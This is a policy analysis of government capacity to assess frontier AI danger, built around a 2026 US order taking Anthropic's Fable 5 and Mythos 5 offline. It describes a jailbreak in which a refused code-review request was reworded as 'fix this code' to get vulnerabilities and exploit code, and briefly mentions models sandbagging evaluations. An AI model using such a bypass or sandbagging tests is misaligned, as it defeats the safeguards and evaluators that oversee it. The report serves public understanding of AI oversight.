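# Government capacity to assess the danger of frontier AI models, and its effect on policy decisions

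## What judging a model's danger requires, and who in government does it

Governments have begun to decide whether companies may release particular AI models or must restrict or withdraw them. The main case so far is the June directive, a US Commerce Department export control order of 12 June 2026 that took Anthropic's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 offline for 18 days. These decisions depend on judging how dangerous a model is, and much of that judgement is technical.

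Before acting on a report from a credible source that users can bypass a new model's protections, an official needs to know what the model can do without them, how reliably the bypass works, and whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. If the danger is serious, she also needs to know which order would reduce the harm, how much that order would hinder people who use the model for good purposes, and what would have to change before she could lift it.

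### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, uses nearly the same definition. Such a model might read a program's code, find security flaws in it and write code to exploit them. This skill is equally useful to a hospital's engineers, who can repair the flaws, and to someone who wants to break into the hospital's network.

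A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Testers could build a copy of the hospital's network, cut it off from the internet, instruct the model to break in, and count its successes over many attempts. They often ask the developer for a version with its protections reduced or removed, because if the model refused, they couldn't tell whether it was able to do the task.

Those protections, called safeguards, stop a model from giving harmful help. The developer may train the model to refuse requests to attack a hospital, or may add a classifier, a separate program that reads requests and blocks the ones it scores as dangerous. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model to get past its safeguards. The user might pose as the hospital's security contractor, or split the attack into twenty requests that each look like ordinary maintenance.

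The official's source has told her that a safeguard failed. How much that matters depends on the capability behind the safeguard and on marginal uplift, which is the harm a model makes possible beyond what other available tools already allow. If a free hacking program gets into the same network just as often, the jailbreak adds little. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body set up by the large developers, applies a similar test, under which a model raises marginal risk when it is more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

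People also use "uplift" more loosely. The FedScoop article *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains it as the help a model gives beyond what a person already knows. In that sense, a novice receives uplift even if a library book would have taught him the same thing, though the model has given him no marginal uplift.

For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides uplift into three kinds: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to reach bigger or better defended victims. A test on the copied hospital network would measure only the chance of success. A model could leave that chance unchanged and still let one criminal attack five hundred hospitals in the time it used to take to attack one.

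### From a test to a decision

The official has four steps to go through, and each calls for different people.

| Step | Question in the hospital example | Expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain evidence | How often does the model break in without its safeguards, and how reliably does the jailbreak work? | Machine-learning engineers, professional hackers who attack systems with permission, staff who can keep an unprotected model secure |
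| Interpret it against a baseline | What could the same attacker do with other tools? | Intelligence analysts who know real attackers, statisticians, engineers who have tested rival models |
| Choose a measure | Which restriction reduces the harm at a tolerable cost? | Lawyers, specialists in the industries that rely on the model, engineers who can judge whether a repair would work |
| Enforce it and later lift it | Has the company complied, and has the danger passed? | Compliance investigators, and the first testers again |

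Evaluators need access to a model to judge its danger, and in the United States much of that access comes from voluntary agreements with developers. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, assess their models before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, bringing the total to five major developers.

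Access to a model is of little use without a good test. CAISI helped make one called DualChem, which consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful purposes. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale AI, the company that worked with CAISI on the test, kept the questions private because a model trained on them could score well without having the skill. According to the company's results, reported by FedScoop, roughly 30 frontier models answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

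DualChem therefore provides some evidence about capability and some about safeguards, but it does not measure how much further a novice would get in a real laboratory with the model's help. Measuring that takes an uplift study, in which testers compare people who have the model with people who have, for example, only the internet. A model may also perform below its real ability in a test, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls sandbagging, and inexperienced testers may take the low score at face value.

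The second step, the choice of baseline, can reverse the verdict on the same evidence. Take some invented figures. Unskilled attackers get into the copied hospital network in 2 of 100 attempts with ordinary tools, in 20 with an older model that anyone can download, and in 23 with the new model. Uplift in the chance of success is a subtraction:

uplift = success rate with the new model − success rate with the baseline

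The new model adds 21 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but 3 compared with the tools that attackers already have. Officials could honestly call the model a serious danger or a minor one, depending on which comparison they use.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines this choice in AI developers' safety policies, which are inconsistent about the baseline they use. According to the paper, the problem with a post-AI baseline is that it shifts as new models are released. If ten successive models each add 3 points to the one before, no single release looks alarming, but attackers end up 30 points better off. When deciding whether to withdraw one model, officials should still compare it with the tools already available, because attackers would keep those tools after the withdrawal. But an official who never looks at the cumulative increase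 will approve a series of small increases whose total she would have refused.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that catastrophes are too rare, and depend too much on circumstances, to give usable absolute figures for a model's total danger. They find comparison easier, but still hard when the baseline is a competitor's model. Companies keep some of their safeguards confidential, outsiders cannot infer all of them from the model's behaviour, and developers appear to lack rigorous ways of rating even their own. Officials need to know about these safeguards because a rival model with the same skill but a much stronger safeguard is hardly an "available tool" for an attacker. The paper is about companies assessing each other, and a government office with access to five developers' models is better placed to make the comparison if it has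 the staff to run the same test on all of them.

Some judgement is needed however good the tests are. *Toward Quantitative Modeling* tries to estimate cyber risk precisely. Its method sets out attack scenarios, estimates what attackers achieve with little or no AI, and then uses experts' opinions to work out how a given benchmark score should change those estimates.

The third step is choosing a measure, and the official will seldom have complete evidence when she does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma: acting early risks an ineffective or unnecessary rule, while waiting risks serious harm. The possible measures also vary widely in severity. She can ask the developer to repair the classifier, limit the model to customers the developer has checked, bar foreign users, or have the model withdrawn altogether. If the jailbreak takes an expert several days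 and the uplift is small, a repair may be enough. If it works at the first attempt and no other tool offers similar help, a month-long repair may come too late. Withdrawal also takes the model away from the hospital's engineers, a loss that is left out if the assessment covers only attackers.

Enforcement, the last step, is simplest while the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and copies stay in circulation whatever the developer does later. Lifting the order requires a condition that someone can check, such as the known jailbreak failing in a thousand attempts. Officials who measured nothing in the first step, before they gave the order, have no earlier result to compare with the new one, so they cannot easily tell whether the repair worked or the danger was small all along.

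### Capacity, authority and influence

People arguing about whether a government "can" judge AI models often confuse technical capacity, authority and influence. Technical capacity is the staff, tools, model access and computing power that let a government test a model and understand the result. Authority is the legal power to give an order. A body has influence when decision-makers listen to it.

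A person or office in government can have the ability to test a model, the legal power to restrict it, or influence over policy without having the other two. For example, a testing laboratory might find that a model breaks into a replica of a hospital network in most attempts, but have no power to order anything and no one reading its report. A licensing office might have the power to keep the model from foreign customers but employ nobody who could run the test, so ministers look elsewhere for advice. An adviser who sees the head of government every morning might be unable to test or order anything, yet the government follows his view.

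Government bodies differ in how much technical capacity and legal authority they have. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) contrasts AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which has both: it crashes cars into walls, publishes what it learns and sets national standards. CAISI has no power to set such standards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but adds that neither federal agencies nor AI companies are legally required to heed it. According to Transformer, several business leaders whom the president listens to helped shape the June directive, although none of them had the authority to issue it.

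A legislature can pay for capacity and grant authority by statute, but influence depends largely on access to the people in charge, who can give or withdraw that access within days.

### The bodies involved

Two of the relevant US bodies belong to the Commerce Department. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards laboratory, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties: it makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses foreign models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls and decides who needs a licence before sending controlled goods,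 software or technology abroad.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, assesses models' cyber capabilities in a classified counterpart to CAISI's work. Its role comes from EO 14409, a June 2026 executive order that called for a classified process for assessing those capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models before release. The NSA's director determines which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026). The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). Developers can decline to provide early access, but they cannot opt out of the assessment. They may never learn its result (Breaking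 Defense, 2026).

The Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the Executive Office of the President, coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists it with the NSA for both the benchmarking process and a new clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity.

The White House advisers are a changing group whose influence comes mostly from being close to the president. They include the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and since October 2026 an "AI czar", Jay Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence. Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials with 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

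The separation between these advisers and CAISI has begun to weaken. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to put three senior CAISI officials under Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press, whose report ABC News carried, that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the findings to suit the industry, while others expect the office to gain prominence and perhaps money, and both could happen.

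Abroad, the main counterparts are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the European Union's AI Office. UK AISI tests models and, like CAISI, cannot regulate anyone, but Transformer judges it to have more influence across its government than CAISI has. It works with the national cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the two testing institutes, has legal authority to oversee general-purpose models, under the EU's AI Act. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert assessment of the same name, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's enforcement powers under the Act.

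## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Several of the US bodies described above took part in the June directive or in the talks that ended it. Public knowledge of the case comes partly from two statements Anthropic published, the three letters Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to the company, which reporters saw, and comments from a few named officials. But nearly everything known about the calls of 11 and 12 June, which led to the order, comes from unnamed people in the administration or close to Anthropic, and each group had reason to blame the other.

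| Date (2026, Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Company statement |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards | Unnamed sources, several outlets |
| 12 June, about 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Unnamed sources close to Anthropic |
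| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Lutnick's letter reaches Anthropic | Company statement; reporters saw the letter |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Both models go offline worldwide | Company statement; the hour comes from press reports |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department | Company spokesperson |
| 26 June | Lutnick allows selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 | Reporters saw the letter |
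| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models | His public post; reporters saw the letter |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Company statement |

### One model in two versions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the model to find and repair software flaws. Everyone else got Fable 5. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) lists the subjects that trigger the switch: cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another.

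Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same ability but includes safeguards to restrict its use, so the safety of its public release depended on those safeguards.

A universal jailbreak would unlock a class of harmful tasks and in effect turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5, while a narrow one gets the model to do one particular thing. As a margin of safety, Anthropic had also set its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user could get past them and still obtain nothing dangerous. The company and the administration disagreed from the start about which of these Amazon had found.

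Before Fable 5's release, testers spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers came from the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic itself. UK AISI did more than 1,000 hours of this testing, according to the launch announcement that Uren cites. Anthropic did not name the US office that took part or give its results.

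Accounts differ on whether the government then agreed to the release. Anthropic says it received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), and a person close to the company said the same in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to the company says only that Anthropic gave notice of the date several times and the government did not object. According to Uren, an official told Axios that the administration had asked for a delay and Anthropic declined. EO 14409, which the president had signed a week before the release, set up only a voluntary process, so officials had no formal way to give or refuse permission, and both sides may be describing the same conversations.

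### The Amazon report

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. According to Anthropic's account of 30 June, Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within days of the release and got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and not the exploit code, which is a step closer to an attack.

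Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and has advised the US government on export controls, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. According to her account in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), the researchers had tried the technique on publicly catalogued flaws and on code in which they had planted flaws, and the report discussed no new vulnerability in real software. She thought officials had misread the report. Anthropic chose her as a reader, which is a reason for some caution about her verdict, but her account of the tests is specific, and the officials quoted in the press do not contradict it.

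If she is right, the report showed that the safeguards failed on certain requests, but not how much the same technique would achieve against software whose flaws nobody had yet found, the task at which Mythos-class models are supposed to stand out. Officials could reasonably worry about that, but they would have needed another test to find out.

There are two versions of how the finding reached the White House. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had been leading the response to Mythos because of what cyberattacks might do to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day, and also told him that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier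 models, including other developers'.

Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), by contrast, cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who says the company was answering an administration request for feedback. Amazon has confirmed neither version and says only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

### The demand and the letter

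On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met chief of staff Wiles, national cyber director Cairncross and other senior officials to discuss the model, according to Politico. By then at least five other companies had called officials, Axios reported, without naming the companies or describing what they had found.

The two sides give conflicting accounts of the next few hours. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. A senior White House official told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours to work with them and used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had not begged or even asked, and had only set the deadline.

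The known times are consistent with parts of both accounts. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 pm would have run out at 2:30 pm, almost three hours before Lutnick's letter arrived, so officials had time to press Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, after it passed. He spoke with senior officials in three calls that day. But the official who told Axios that the talks had gone on for hours placed them early on Friday, which is harder to reconcile with the claim by a person close to Anthropic that officials first asked for Amodei around noon.

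Amodei's answer is also in dispute. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the administration's AI czar, gave his account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Unlike most of the people who talked to reporters, Sacks put his name to his account. But it is second-hand, since he presented it as what he believed after conversations with people inside and outside the government.

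The senior official who spoke to Politico gave a milder version, in which Amodei asked for more time and information and made no commitment to pull the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and posed less risk than a broader jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios the company's first position was that it would do nothing because the issue was not real. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

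In all these accounts, Amodei did not agree that afternoon to take the model down. It is much less clear that he refused to repair it. Anthropic's eventual repair involved training a new classifier, which is hard to imagine anyone doing in 90 minutes. An offer to "fix or withdraw" within that time would therefore have been, in practice, a demand to withdraw.

Anthropic then received an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The letter's central sentence, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination abroad or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement included deemed exports, which are transfers of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own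 foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and was to remain in force until further notice.

The letter did not describe the jailbreak. Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that Lutnick cited a risk of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, which gave him grounds to act under export law. Anthropic learned from the letter which risk the department was citing, but not which finding had persuaded officials that the risk was real.

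The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A worldwide shutdown was also roughly what officials had demanded earlier that day.

### What officials had in hand

When Lutnick signed, officials had Amazon's findings and the NSA's reported opinion. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that White House officials asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities, and that the agency said it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails. A White House official told Politico that officials had "run" Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof".

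Those descriptions could cover anything from an analyst reading Amazon's report and finding it plausible to a team reproducing the bypass and trying to extend it. Neither outlet says how much work was done, and the agency had at most about a day. Its reported answer addressed only whether the safeguards could fail, not marginal uplift, and neither outlet mentions a comparison with other models.

The NSA may also have had a position before Fable 5 came out. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the agency was already pushing for emergency export controls. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive an earlier version of Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls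 over this. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had withdrawn the firm's access without needing a threat.

The administration may have acted in June partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This claim comes from one unnamed source cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the evidence behind the suspicion is unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House never raised the matter when discussing the jailbreak. If officials did have such intelligence, it could justify more urgency than Amazon's report alone, but there is no public evidence to check it against.

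CAISI's role is the hardest to establish. Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and later safeguards, but does not say when they tested the originals. They may have had results before 12 June, or they may have started only after the models were offline. The accounts in Politico, WIRED, Axios and Fortune do not place CAISI in the meetings or calls that led to the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

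### From impasse to partial approval

Over the weekend Lutnick held several calls with Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, and Sarah Heck, its head of external affairs. On Monday 15 June the company's technical staff met government researchers at the Commerce Department. According to WIRED, the staff included Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangers, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director took part for the government, and Lutnick joined by telephone from the G7 summit in France. Anthropic repeated that officials were overstating the risk, a view that more than 80 cybersecurity specialists had supported in an open letter the day before. The talks ended with the controls still in place.

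At that stage, the condition for lifting the restrictions may have been impossible to meet. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that users could not bypass at all, and many security experts say no developer knows how to build such guardrails. By 18 June, Politico was reporting a different kind of deal, under which the two sides would restore access and jointly develop a way to judge when a future jailbreak was serious.

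The first concession came on 26 June, when Lutnick wrote in a letter to Brown that the talks had yielded "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 US institutions were approved, including large companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of Anthropic and of the approved institutions no longer needed a licence. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

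Mythos 5 thus came back first, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline. That makes sense if the danger lay in who could use the model. A vetted power company has no need to jailbreak Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was open to anybody and depended on its classifiers. But officials knew on 12 June that Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, and the order covered it anyway. Distrust over the Glasswing list may explain why, though the letters, as reported, do not mention it.

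What changed between the two letters is uncertain. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not determine what steps had satisfied the government. People familiar with the talks told them that Amodei had stepped back from the negotiations and that this had reduced friction. A day after the second letter, the agency whose opinion had helped bring about the order was still not satisfied. The Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve Fable 5's return, though other agencies had concluded that it was safe, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

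### The retests and the repair

While the models were offline, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and ran the same tasks on other models. All the results below are Anthropic's own.

Anthropic reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration: five older Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8), GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and had yielded only routine defensive work.

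On these figures, what Amazon obtained gave close to zero marginal uplift, and a foreign intelligence service could have got the same output from a Chinese model. If the tests were fair, that is strong evidence that the Amazon report didn't justify withdrawing Fable 5. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome, and its account omits success rates, numbers of attempts and how much help each model received. Without those details, readers can't distinguish a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts from one that finds it every time. The comparison also covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the same bypass would have produced on harder ones.

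Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to catch the reported behaviour, and says that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the remainder, according to the company, the model may give information too general to help an attacker. That second claim matters because attackers can try again. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

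1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The block rate is therefore reassuring mainly if what gets through is as harmless as Anthropic says, or if the company notices and stops users who keep trying. A high block rate against one known technique also does not measure how well the classifier blocks variations of it.

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gives no figure. Moussouris had told the Washington Examiner in June that nobody could prevent what Amazon had done without making the models worse at finding bugs and testing fixes.

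When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own retests, that older model found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same exploit demonstration, so the user may still get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's safeguards refuse the request. If the retests are right, there was little danger for the repair to remove.

An independent assessment could help settle which it was, and CAISI appears to have made one. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only known source for this verdict, since a law firm's later summary of the case repeats it but appears to rely on Anthropic's post. CAISI's silence doesn't necessarily mean that it disagrees, because administration officials had reportedly told it in June to stop making its evaluations public,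 according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. If Anthropic has reported the verdict accurately, CAISI thought well even of the old safeguards, which Amazon had bypassed. Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI tested them against Amazon's technique or only in general.

### The terms for lifting the controls

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now" presented, according to a post on X quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not explain how BIS had measured those risks or how far they had fallen.

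His letter to Brown named three commitments by Anthropic, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company would look for security risks and deal with them before others raised them, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic published a longer list the same day:

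- For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work with the evaluators.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
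- It will work with officials and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic says some of this continues nearly two years of cooperation. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

The promised computing power and staff would add to the government's technical capacity, but they would come from Anthropic, whose models the government would be testing. The commitments in Lutnick's letter are much vaguer. An official could check whether Anthropic had reported an attack that later came to light, but could hardly measure whether the company had been "proactive" enough. As reported, the letter includes no required block rate and no test that Fable 5 must keep passing.

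Commerce also reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter does not define what would trigger this and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers, who had lost the models without warning, received no protection either. The commitments apply only to Anthropic, so another developer facing a similar report would not learn from them how to keep its own model online.

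## The view that officials lacked the expertise to judge the evidence

On 14 June, two days after the June directive, a group of cybersecurity specialists published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Lutnick and national cyber director Cairncross to lift it. They believed officials had mistaken a normal skill of any good coding model for a new danger. Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and now works for Corridor, an AI security start-up, organised the letter. SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives.

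### The critics' case

Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to the specialist Katie Moussouris, who described the researchers' requests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and used several manual steps to turn the output into scripts that tested the repairs.

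Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Security teams find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers helping with this work the most valuable thing an AI model can do for them.

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos distinguished small feats of hacking from large ones. Amazon got Fable 5 to find individual flaws and write a proof of concept, a short program showing that a flaw is real. Mythos can work through an enormous code base for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a complete attack. Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do this. Stamos said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs.

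The letter's signatories added that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese model Kimi could all do what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

Their case rests on four claims:

1. A model is dangerous to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not get elsewhere.
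2. The officials who decided on the order did not compare Fable 5 with other models.
3. A competent comparison would have changed their decision.
4. A government that cannot make such comparisons will issue orders that are broad and sudden and do not tell the company how to comply.

### What to compare with what

The claim about danger is the principle of marginal uplift, which officials seem to have accepted but applied differently from the critics. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. The critics compared what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5 with what other models would produce, while the official compared the underlying model, whose full abilities a better jailbreak might release, with its rivals.

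Both comparisons are reasonable, but they lead to different conclusions. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability. Stamos himself calls it probably the best model for finding bugs and says it is especially good at writing working exploits. If "fix this code" was the first sign of a wider weakness in the safeguards, a comparison limited to Amazon's examples would understate the danger.

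Stamos's partial answer is that getting a code-repair request past the classifier does not show that the model, which was also trained to refuse offensive work, would go on to build an attack. But it doesn't show that the model would refuse either, and a few days of testing by one company could not settle the question.

Moussouris's stronger claim, that there was no bypass, is harder to accept. Fable 5 refused one request and then did much of the same work when the researchers reworded it. Anthropic itself calls the technique a bypass, though a minor one. As Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find weaknesses in someone else's software.

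### Who decided, and with what help

Few of the people known to have taken part in the decision had a technical background. Treasury Secretary Bessent ran a hedge fund, and Lutnick led the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, is a trade lawyer who worked on import duties at the Commerce Department during the first Trump administration. Cairncross, also a lawyer, was a senior Republican National Committee official and ran a foreign aid agency before becoming national cyber director. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, is a political strategist.

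*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) lists several White House aides who joined some of the calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They included Will Scharf, the staff secretary and a former federal prosecutor, and Richard Walters, a deputy chief of staff. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said Lutnick called Amodei on the president's instructions.

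This is weaker evidence than it may seem. Cabinet members are usually generalists, and a former fund manager can make a sound decision about a software flaw if someone competent explains it to him. Bessent had also followed Mythos closely and helped get EO 14409 finished, so he was not new to the subject. The quality of the technical advice the group received before Lutnick signed matters more than its members' own expertise.

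The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, probably had little of this expertise to offer. In 2025 the administration requested $303 million for BIS, of which $6 million, or about 2%, was for specialised engineers and technical experts (Axios, 2025). Assuming each expert cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the money would pay for 24 people. They would have to cover chips, aircraft parts and everything else the bureau controls.

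The next year's request was much larger. According to Legis1, Kessler asked Congress for another $215 million and called his enforcement unit overburdened. Rep. Young Kim's office (2026) says the request would double the budget to support enforcement, including efforts to keep advanced chips from reaching China. More investigators would help BIS catch smugglers but not compare AI models. These figures do not show how many people at the bureau, if any, could test a model.

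A year earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told Congress that the Commerce Department needed more technical staff to design and monitor export controls on chips, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). Anthropic wanted those controls tightened, so Clark had an interest in making this argument.

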